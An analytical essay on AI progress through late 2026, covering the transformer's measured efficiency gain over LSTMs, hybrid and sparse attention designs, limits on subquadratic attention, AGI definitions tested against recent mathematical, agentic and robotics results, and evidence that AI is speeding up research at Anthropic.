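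Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in "The Hardware Lottery" (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the chips and software of its day, even if a rival idea is better. Researchers knew how to train neural networks with backpropagation by the 1980s, but deep networks became practical only when researchers began running them on graphics chips designed for video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to detect cats in video stills. A year later another team trained a network of similar size on three machines with graphics chips. The transformer suits these chips much better than a recurrent network does because it can be trained in parallel, so with different chips, recurrent networks might have remained the leading approach.

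Neither argument shows that the design was unimportant. Like the transformer, an LSTM is a general method with little built-in knowledge of language, and Sutton's lesson does not predict which of the two will gain more from extra computation. Hooker's argument is about how fast each design runs on a given chip, not how much a model learns per operation, which experiments can measure.

### How much computation the transformer saved

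*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) investigates which inventions reduced the computation needed to train language models. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Such improvements are measured as compute-equivalent gain. If a new method reaches a certain loss with a tenth of the FLOP an old method needs, its gain is 10.

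The team began with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters and changed one component at a time, such as the way it encodes positions or normalises vectors. Most changes altered efficiency by less than a factor of two. Returning four components to roughly their early form made the transformer only 1.33 times less efficient, so such refinements since 2017 explain very little of the 22,000-fold gain.

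The team then trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, and fitted a curve to the best results for each design:

*L* = 1.9 + *aC*^(−α)

Here 1.9 is the estimated loss of a perfect model, *C* is the training compute, and *a* and α are fitted separately for each design. The exponent α was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. That looks like a small difference, but its effect grows with scale. To bring the loss down from 3.4 above the minimum to 2.5 above it, an LSTM needs (3.4/2.5)^(1/0.067), or about 98, times more compute. A transformer needs only about 27 times more, so its advantage grows about 3.6-fold along the way. The measured gap was 7.9 times at the higher loss and 29 times at the lower one. More generally,

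*f*(*C*) ∝ *C*^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ *C*^0.28

where *f*(*C*) is the transformer's gain over an LSTM trained with compute *C*. Each tenfold increase in *C* therefore nearly doubles the gain.

Extending the curves gives a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and 352-fold at 2023 levels, which the team took to be 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The later change from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance of model size and data contributes a factor of 3.7, and the other improvements contribute about 2.6. Multiplying the 2023 gain by these two factors gives about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, the team measured each one's share in logarithms. ln 352 / ln 3,360 is 0.72, so the move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72 per cent of the gains the team could explain.

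These results suggest that the design and the computing power multiplied each other's effects. Switching to transformers cut the compute a small laboratory needed by a factor of about eight, whereas for a company with a 2023 budget the factor was in the hundreds. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, and at that rate it takes about four years to make up a factor of 352. A field limited to LSTMs might therefore have been about four years behind by 2023, if investors had kept spending at the same pace. They might well have slowed down, because each extra dollar would have bought a smaller improvement.

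The figure of 352 is very uncertain. The gap was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3, where a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of only half a per cent. The largest transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, by the usual rule of thumb, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curve across almost five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the exponents 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total gain of 3,360 fell to 485 or rose to 35,860.

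The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage. The team tuned the learning rate the same way for both designs, but found little earlier work on scaling up LSTMs, whereas many researchers have spent years scaling up transformers. The team also used a plain one-layer LSTM of a kind available in 2012 rather than a later version. In training, corrections passed back through only 32 tokens at a time. Better settings might narrow the gap considerably.

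In other ways, the experiment probably understates the transformer's advantage. The texts were only 128 tokens long, and Kaplan and colleagues had found that LSTMs fall behind mainly on later tokens. Counting operations also ignores the time chips spend idle when training a recurrent network, so a comparison in hours or dollars would favour the transformer more. On balance, the finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is much more secure than any particular figure for 2023, but it applies only to language. In image recognition, convolutional networks matched transformers at similar compute, so the transformer was evidently not essential there.

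### Cheaper alternatives to full attention

The transformer succeeded partly because it uses computation well, so a design that uses it better could replace it. Its weak point is full attention, which requires computation that grows with the square of the text's length. Developers have several ways to reduce that computation.

Sparse attention limits each query to some of the earlier tokens. The simplest version is a sliding window of the most recent ones. DeepSeek introduced a more flexible version in September 2025. A small component called an indexer, which takes little computation, scores all the earlier tokens, and the main attention operation processes only the highest-scoring ones, for example 2,048 out of 128,000. DeepSeek reported that this more than halved the cost of training and running models on long texts, with comparable performance. The work is still quadratic because the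 indexer has to score every earlier token, but the quadratic part takes much less computation.

Linear attention removes the softmax. The output at position *t* is then the sum of (*q*ₜ · *k*ⱼ)*v*ⱼ over the tokens *j* up to *t*, and a program can calculate this sum without storing each token. It keeps one matrix *S* and updates it at every step:

*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ, output = *S*ₜ*q*ₜ

If each key and each value has 128 numbers, *S* has 16,384 numbers however long the text is. Ordinary attention would store 25.6 million numbers per head for a text of 100,000 tokens. But all the tokens share one matrix, so they can blur together and the model cannot look up a single one exactly. Newer versions either let old information fade or correct what the matrix already holds.

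State space models also carry a memory of fixed size, but they come from the equations engineers use to describe systems that change over time. In their simplest form,

*h*ₜ = *A*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ*x*ₜ, output = *C*ₜ*h*ₜ

where *x*ₜ is the current input and *h*ₜ the memory. Mamba, the best-known example, adjusts the update according to the current token, so that a model can learn to store a name and skip a filler word. This closely resembles an old recurrent network, except that there is no nonlinear function between one memory and the next. Two neighbouring steps can therefore be merged into one step of the same form, which lets chips process a long text in parallel during training. Linear attention has the same advantage. Both bring back the recurrent network's small memory without its slow training, which gives some support to Hooker's view that poor fit with the hardware had held recurrence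 back.

Hybrids combine several of these mechanisms in one model. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. Only the full-attention layers need a store that grows with the text, so if 96 full-attention layers might need 400 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens, 96 layers in this ratio would need about 100. According to *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026), more full-attention layers make a model better at finding exact details in a long text but more expensive to run.

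### Is the 2017 design being replaced?

Hybrids have quickly become common. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Alibaba, covers 59 model releases from 14 families and classifies all but one. Hybrids made up none of the 6 classified releases from 2022–2023, 9 of the 25 from 2024–2025, and 17 of the 27 from 2026, up to 22 September. Some of these hybrids mix full attention with sliding-window attention and have no recurrent layers.

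The survey also covered eleven leading open-weight models, all of which keep direct token retrieval. This means that at least some layers store separate records of earlier tokens and can pick out particular ones. One model, K2-Horizon, still uses full attention in every layer. MiniMax has changed its approach twice, going from a hybrid of linear and ordinary attention back to full attention, and then to a mixture of full and sparse layers.

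These counts show what developers have chosen, which may differ from what works best. Tan and colleagues picked the releases by hand, and they caution that a model's ranking also depends on its size, data and later training. The survey is also a poor guide to Claude, GPT and Gemini, whose makers keep most details of their designs secret. OpenAI and Google's open-weight models offer some clues. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 among the models that keep full attention in only a minority of layers.

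A large experiment helps explain why developers keep those layers. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens each. The models included standard transformers and three families of linear models (here, both linear attention and state space models). Some versions had an extra component that mixes each token with the three before it. With this component, even the simplest linear model had a higher average score than the transformers on 13 standard tests at every size. This is strong evidence for the mechanisms that need less computation, because the study tuned every model's learning rate and compared designs of the same size.

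The same models did badly on a much simpler task. Allen-Zhu gave them a few short statements of people's birth years, mixed with 500 unrelated tokens, and asked for one of the years. Every linear model scored lower than the transformers of its size. Standard tests mostly measure knowledge stored in a model's parameters, which linear models hold well, so these tests can miss a weakness at finding information in the prompt. An agent that has to find one line in a large program would run into this weakness all the time, but adding a few full-attention layers remedies it with fairly little extra computation.

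The evidence against sparse attention is more theoretical. *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (Ding, 2026) considers a task with a long table of random bits and several further blocks of bits. Each block gives one digit of an address, depending on whether it contains an odd or even number of ones, and the model has to report the bit at that address in the table. Two layers of full attention can solve this perfectly. Ding proves that a sparse transformer with a fixed number of layers does hardly better than guessing if each query uses too few tokens relative to the input's length.

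Ding suggests that this limit may help explain why open-weight models, most of which now use sparse attention, have fallen further behind closed ones, but the proof gives little support to that idea. Ding also shows that a sparse transformer with *L* layers can solve the task if each query uses *k* tokens and *k*^(*L*−1) is larger than the table. With *k* at 2,048, three layers are enough for a table of four million bits, and leading models have dozens of layers. The timing is also weak evidence. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro uses sparse attention, yet it was closer to the closed models at its release than Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek-R1 were at theirs.

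Mixtures are therefore replacing the layer that Vaswani and colleagues published, at least in models whose designs are public. The ability to look up individual earlier tokens has lasted. It came from Bahdanau's translator and became central in the transformer.

### Proofs that attention must be slow

For several years theorists had a more general reason to think that nothing requiring much less computation could fully replace attention. Alman and Yu (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, studied the task of finding the most similar pair among *n* documents. Checking every pair takes about *n*²/2 comparisons. They proved that no method can do substantially better in the worst case, and that a single attention unit can solve a version of the task. It would follow that any model whose computation grows more slowly than the square of its input length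 cannot do something a transformer can.

However, the proof assumed the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which concerns the problem of setting the variables in a logical formula to true or false so that every clause in the formula holds. With *n* variables there are 2^*n* possible settings. According to SETH, no method is much faster than trying them all once the clauses are allowed to be long enough.

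A problem called Orthogonal Vectors links formulas to documents. The task is to decide whether two lists of vectors of 0s and 1s contain a pair, one from each list, whose dot product is zero. To turn a formula into this problem, we split its *n* variables into two halves, each with 2^(*n*/2) possible settings. For each setting, we write a vector with a 0 for every clause it satisfies and a 1 for every clause it does not. Two settings, one from each half, together satisfy the whole formula exactly when no clause has a 1 in both vectors, which means that their dot product is zero. Each list has *N* = 2^(*n*/2) vectors, so a method that solved Orthogonal Vectors in *N*^(2−ε) steps would solve the formula in about 2^(*n*(1−ε/2)) steps, and SETH would be false. Similar conversions lead from vectors to documents and to attention.

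In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted SETH with algorithms far faster than trying every setting of a formula's variables. Proofs about attention that relied on SETH lost their support. The refutation does not disprove the conjecture that Orthogonal Vectors needs roughly quadratic time, because a fast algorithm for Orthogonal Vectors would give a fast one for formulas, but not the reverse. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, notes that this conjecture is still open. Huang and Chen (2026), in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, derive a quadratic limit for attention directly from the conjecture, so the refutation does not affect their result. But SETH was one of the main reasons to believe the conjecture, so it is now reasonable to be less confident in it.

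Even if the conjecture fell too, developers might not get a method they could use. Some faster algorithms for attention already exist, and they are of little practical help. Gupta, Huang and colleagues, in *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature*, gave a method that beats quadratic time for short keys, however large the attention scores are. Huang and Chen improved it to roughly

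*n*^(2 − 2/(⌊*d*/2⌋ + 1))

steps, where *d* is the number of entries in a key and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With 2 or 3 entries the work is almost proportional to the length of the text. With 64 entries, as in the 2017 models, the exponent is about 1.94. For a text of a million tokens, that would save a factor of about 2.3, before allowing for other factors that the formula leaves out and that grow with *d*. These would probably wipe out the saving.

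The old proofs never ruled out a useful model that needs less computation either, because they concerned the hardest possible inputs. A model can fail on some of those and still write good code. The practical evidence matters more and is less encouraging. The blog post *Debunking claims about subquadratic attention* argues that every mechanism its author knows of either remains quadratic in practice or does worse than full attention on tests of ability. Hybrids avoid this dilemma by doing a smaller amount of quadratic computation.

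### An experiment that could settle it

A better test of the transformer's importance would extend Gundlach and colleagues' comparison to much larger models. *ArchSpace* (2026) offers a template. For each of two hybrid designs, it trains a series of models at five compute budgets, tunes the learning rate and batch size for each combination of model and budget, fits a scaling law, and checks its predictions against larger runs. Researchers could do the same for transformers, well-tuned LSTMs and modern recurrent designs.

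Allen-Zhu puts the cost of training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens at roughly $100,000, which is modest by the industry's standards. That run would take about 5 × 10²² FLOP, nearly four times the level for which the gain of 352 was extrapolated. An LSTM would take longer to train with the same number of operations, so the comparison should report chip hours as well as FLOP. It should also test retrieval from long prompts. Comparing some abilities would require still larger runs. In Allen-Zhu's study, no design could reliably combine two facts from the prompt without writing out its reasoning, so that test could not distinguish between the designs.

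If the gap at 10²² FLOP were in the hundreds, the transformer would explain much of why today's models arrived so soon. If it stayed near ten, companies could have closed it with less than two more years of growth in computing power. Hooker's argument would be harder to test fairly, because the test would require chips and software that engineers had spent years adapting to recurrent networks. No experiment can show whether companies would have bought as much computing power if the first large language models had improved more slowly.

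## How general are the abilities reached by 2026?

The models of late 2026 are far more capable than those of a year earlier. They have settled some of the best-known open problems in mathematics, yet they still fail at some everyday tasks. Whether they count as AGI depends on the definition, and three of the best-known definitions lead to different conclusions.

### Three definitions of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind grade systems by how well they perform on most cognitive tasks. Above the "Emerging" level, a Competent system performs at least at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert at the 90th and a Virtuoso at the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. DeepMind's AlphaGo reached the Virtuoso level, but only at Go.

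Morris and colleagues sort systems only into "narrow" and "general", so Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel propose five degrees of breadth in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on Morris and colleagues' levels, finds that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human thinking and lack robust comparisons with people. Aguilera Briones adds that no fixed procedure governs how the levels or their tests may change.

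In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score AI systems on ten abilities taken from psychologists' research on human intelligence, each worth up to 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57. Of the 43 points GPT-5 missed, 22 were for three kinds of memory, including all 10 for storing new information long-term.

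GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics because the standard is an educated adult, not a great mathematician, so a model that proves a famous conjecture would score no higher on this scale. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the components equally, because a system with no lasting memory could still score 90. Multiplying the components instead of adding them would give GPT-5 a score of zero.

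OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This is in some ways the strictest of the three definitions. A system has to outperform people, while the other two only require it to match them, and it has to work without much supervision. Taken literally, "economically valuable work" also includes cleaning, nursing and building, though abilities that nobody would pay for don't count.

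### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

The most striking results of 2026 are in mathematics. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid has nearly 2*n* such pairs, because most points have a neighbour to the right and another above. Some arrangements do slightly better, but Erdős conjectured that none does much better: for any ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed ε, arbitrarily large sets of points can exceed the limit. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

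In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a weaker relative of SETH, on which some of the proofs about attention relied. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the version of the same formula problem in which each clause contains three variables. The known methods were faster than trying all 2^*n* settings but still took about 2^(*cn*) steps for some constant *c*, and the hypothesis said that *c* could not be made arbitrarily close to zero. The new algorithms take 2^(o(*n*)) steps, where o(*n*) stands for something that grows more slowly than *n*. They also refute SETH, because SETH implies the weaker hypothesis. Anthropic reported that its model had found the central algorithm with no human input. Whether P equals NP remains open, since a running time such as 2^√*n* would still grow faster than any polynomial.

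On 23 November Anthropic, followed by OpenAI, released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. Herbst (2026), in *167 Years, Then a Week*, describes this as a problem that computer scientists had treated since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP. It compares two quantities that look almost the same. For a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), they are

determinant = *ad* − *bc*

permanent = *ad* + *bc*

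The determinant and the permanent of a 20-by-20 matrix are each a sum of 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, products. A standard shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand arithmetic steps. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix.

Three days earlier, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, had resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis, from 1859, limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. It implies that the number of primes below a large *x* differs from a standard estimate by less than √*x* ln *x* / (8π). When *x* is a trillion, that limit is about 1.1 million, compared with 37.6 billion primes below *x*.

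These successes are part of a broader pattern. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. Counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade, which suggests that AI's abilities extend well beyond finding counterexamples. The count includes problems that people solved with a lot of help from AI, so it does not measure what models do alone.

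*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the hundreds of papers that OpenAI released in early October. OpenAI's model had produced results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems. OpenAI described 63 per cent of these results as full solutions, which is about 234 problems, or 6 per cent of those attempted. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. This success rate is impressive for problems that had defeated specialists, but the model still usually failed. Those failures hardly matter in mathematics, because a proof checker can filter them out and a single correct proof settles a problem permanently.

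Success in mathematics also doesn't translate quickly into other work. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for the October results, though he expected some of the ideas to become useful once people understood them.

### Long tasks

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, has a measure that is closer to ordinary work. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it should succeed half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve that can be written as

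*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *P* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *h* is the horizon and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon says nothing about how long the model itself works, which may be minutes.

The best public model had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. It found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of tenfold growth per year. METR's earlier *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had put the doubling time since 2019 at seven months.

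The trend is more certain than the figure of 27 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, since those times often come from only a few people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But if METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical skilled people, the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 27-hour estimate could become anything from 12 to 62 hours.

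A 50 per cent success rate is also far below what most employers expect. If *b* is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to 6.75 hours, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes. The 16-minute figure extrapolates the curve further than the data can support, but it shows why a model can finish a three-day project and still get a short one wrong.

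Results from inside the companies are lower. OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of the research tasks that staff delegate to them and that would take a person two to four hours (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). That suggests a horizon of perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds an even larger gap at 80 per cent success, where estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam derived the estimates from a general index of ability, not from direct tests. Internal results may also be lower because staff give agents vague instructions or jobs they are stuck on themselves, but a gap this large is hard to explain by these factors alone. Much real work also lacks the clear instructions and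 definite way to succeed that METR's tasks have.

### Work without checkable answers

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can score each attempt, and METR also tested models on some tasks where no program can. It asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays both findings from *MIT Technology Review*.

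Two tasks are a small sample, and Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. But OpenAI's account of its own laboratory is consistent with the results from those two tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still choose the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

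### Physical skill

Controlling a robot tests whether a language model's abilities extend to physical tasks. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested models on ten tasks using a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each task, a model got five practice episodes and then ten scored ones, all in different rooms. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

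Astra's 61 successes were spread unevenly across the tasks. Forty came from four tasks that it completed every time: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and walking to a goal. Every model succeeded at the walking task every time. In the other six tasks, Astra succeeded in only 21 of 60 episodes. All the models together got five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

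Models have also improved rapidly at operating real robots, though from a low base. The robotics company XDOF had models operate a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 per cent of the time, compared with 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

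Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five sets of robot tests. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent in a year, then to 43 per cent in the next three months. General language models now hold the top two places in its ranking, ahead of every system designed for robots. However, most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and robots are still slow. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* attributes some of the delay to the time a model spends thinking between commands.

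Language models also depend on other software for some of their success. Researchers at Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pre-trained controller.

### Learning on the job

In the humanoid test, a model could keep only the files it had written when it moved from practice to the scored episodes. An agent doing office work has much the same limit. Reynolds regards long prompts and stored documents as ways to "fake persistence", and by that standard the score of zero for long-term storage still holds.

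That may be too harsh, because the files could include programs as well as notes. A program that reliably presses the right piano key is close to a skill. Files are less useful for skills that are hard to put into words or code, such as handling wet cloth or knowing which colleague to ask.

### Why ability is so uneven

In late November an AI proof settled a problem that had been open since the 1970s, and in the same week the best available models could not put a sock in a washing machine. This combination would be bizarre in a person. Psychologists speak of general intelligence because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that the debate about AGI has largely ignored their research. Nothing guarantees that a machine that can prove a theorem can also do the laundry, though we would naturally assume so of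 a person.

It is easier to train AI to write proofs than to handle laundry. A proof consists of symbols, and a model can learn from centuries of mathematical writing. A checker can mark each attempt exactly, so the model can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. There is much less recorded data on how fingers should grip cloth, which changes shape each time someone touches it, and a robot that drops a shirt has to continue from where the shirt fell. People find laundry easy because they have years of practice using their hands, so how hard a task feels to them is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI.

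If this explanation is right, the gaps should close fastest where developers can build good simulators or automatic checks, which fits the recent progress in robotics. They should close more slowly where only an expert can judge the work, or where its quality becomes clear only with time.

### Applying the definitions

| Definition | Do late-2026 models qualify? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, Competent level | Probably, for self-contained tasks of a few hours; doubtful for whole jobs | Whether "most tasks" includes judgement and learning over months |
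| *A Definition of AGI*, 100 points | No | No lasting memory, which caps the score at 90 |
| OpenAI's charter | No | Human direction, reliability and physical work |

The first verdict is the least certain, and a critic could easily dispute it in either direction by choosing different tasks. Our working definition is close to the Competent level, so whether models meet it is uncertain for the same reason. Today's best models seem to meet it for much of the work that people can specify in advance and check afterwards, but they do not yet meet it for work that requires deciding what is worth doing.

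The verdicts also depend on different kinds of progress. A model with a good long-term memory might gain 10 points on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues without producing anything of economic value. Competent household robots would count heavily under OpenAI's definition but not at all under that of Morris and colleagues, which excludes physical work.

### How the three views have fared

People who expect a break in history predicted that abilities would keep rising with computing power and would reach original research, and their predictions about abilities have been the best of the three camps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that events are several months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario, citing METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. Naam's comparison is evidence against them, because at 80 per cent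 success the scenario implied task lengths more than 100 times those that OpenAI and Google observe in their own work. If AI could still handle only tasks of a few hours in the companies' own work at the end of 2027, while handling tasks of several weeks on tests, the argument that rising test scores will lead to an automated workforce would look much weaker. Several useful research projects that AI had chosen itself would strengthen that argument.

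Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, warned that success on tests is weak evidence of success at work. The gap between METR's figures and the companies' own fits their warning well, and Kapoor told *MIT Technology Review* that he was not surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks. Their view explains less about mathematics. Narayanan believes that most tasks are unlike chess, where computation is the main limit on human performance, but research mathematics has turned out to be more like chess than most people expected. If METR's staff began to adopt tests designed by AI, or if the success rate on delegated tasks caught up with the success rate on benchmarks, there would be less reason to expect people to keep directing the work.

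This year's results have weakened the sceptics' case most in mathematics and least in household robotics. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender argued in *「超知能」近づく？* that the summer's mathematical results were less novel than they appeared, but that is much harder to maintain about the autumn's results. LeCun's claim that language models are helpless in the physical world now needs qualifying, since such models lead the robot rankings, though he can fairly cite robots' difficulty with laundry. A robot that learned housework as quickly as a person would refute him, but his claim would be stronger if robot scores levelled off in 2027 while the models behind them kept improving at everything else.

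## Is AI speeding up its own development?

Good's intelligence explosion depends on a loop in which AI improves AI research and the research produces better AI. If AI speeds up research only once, it could still be as important as electricity, but a break in history becomes much more likely if each speed-up leads to another. Three claims are easy to confuse here. The evidence is strong that AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies and fairly good that it makes their research faster, but nobody has shown that the speed-up sustains itself.

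### Who writes the code

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI wrote over 80 per cent of approved code at Anthropic in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. These are the company's own figures, but Google and OpenAI describe similarly heavy use.

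The amount of code written is a poor measure of research progress. Anthropic's engineers each produced about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates their gain in productivity. When code is easier to write, people write more of it for less important purposes. One reader of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, objected that a team might test more ideas than before but find good ones about as often.

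### Trials and surveys of developers

METR ran the best-known experiment on AI and programming in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent.

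The slowdown is weak evidence about today's models, which are far better. In a follow-up study, developers expected so much help from AI that its most enthusiastic users, and the tasks that would gain most from it, tended to be missing from the data. METR (2026) concluded that its new estimate was probably a lower bound on the true gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged some developers from taking part.

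The 2025 trial is still a reason not to rely on people's estimates of their own speed. In a May survey of technical workers, METR (2026) therefore asked separately about speed and the value of the work. A researcher who makes ten charts in the time one used to take is not ten times as productive if only one chart was needed. Respondents reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff had reported roughly fourfold gains with Claude Mythos Preview, but METR (2026) had found an earlier survey by the company to be weak evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

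### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, a METR team worked inside Anthropic to measure the pace of research more directly (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

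METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests.

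The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could instead support the view that abilities jumped once with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise improved at the old rate. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, a broader claim than METR's finding about well-specified tasks.

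METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, although it thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

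The 80 per cent figure is open to challenge even without the missing evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would also give them more computing power for experiments, which is separate from the compute that trains the final model. The argument uses a simple formula for the speed of software progress:

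speed ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If both inputs double, the speed doubles, but only a little over half of the gain (measured in logarithms) comes from labour. After allowing for growth in research compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Progress has also sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures, at about the time developers introduced reasoning models and began using more reinforcement learning.

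If AI did double the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that better software and more training compute each contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute keeps contributing one unit, doubling the total to four requires software to improve three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress grows only with the square root of labour, so labour must increase about ninefold. Cotra also allows for a smaller effect on software, giving a range of four to nine, and then raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

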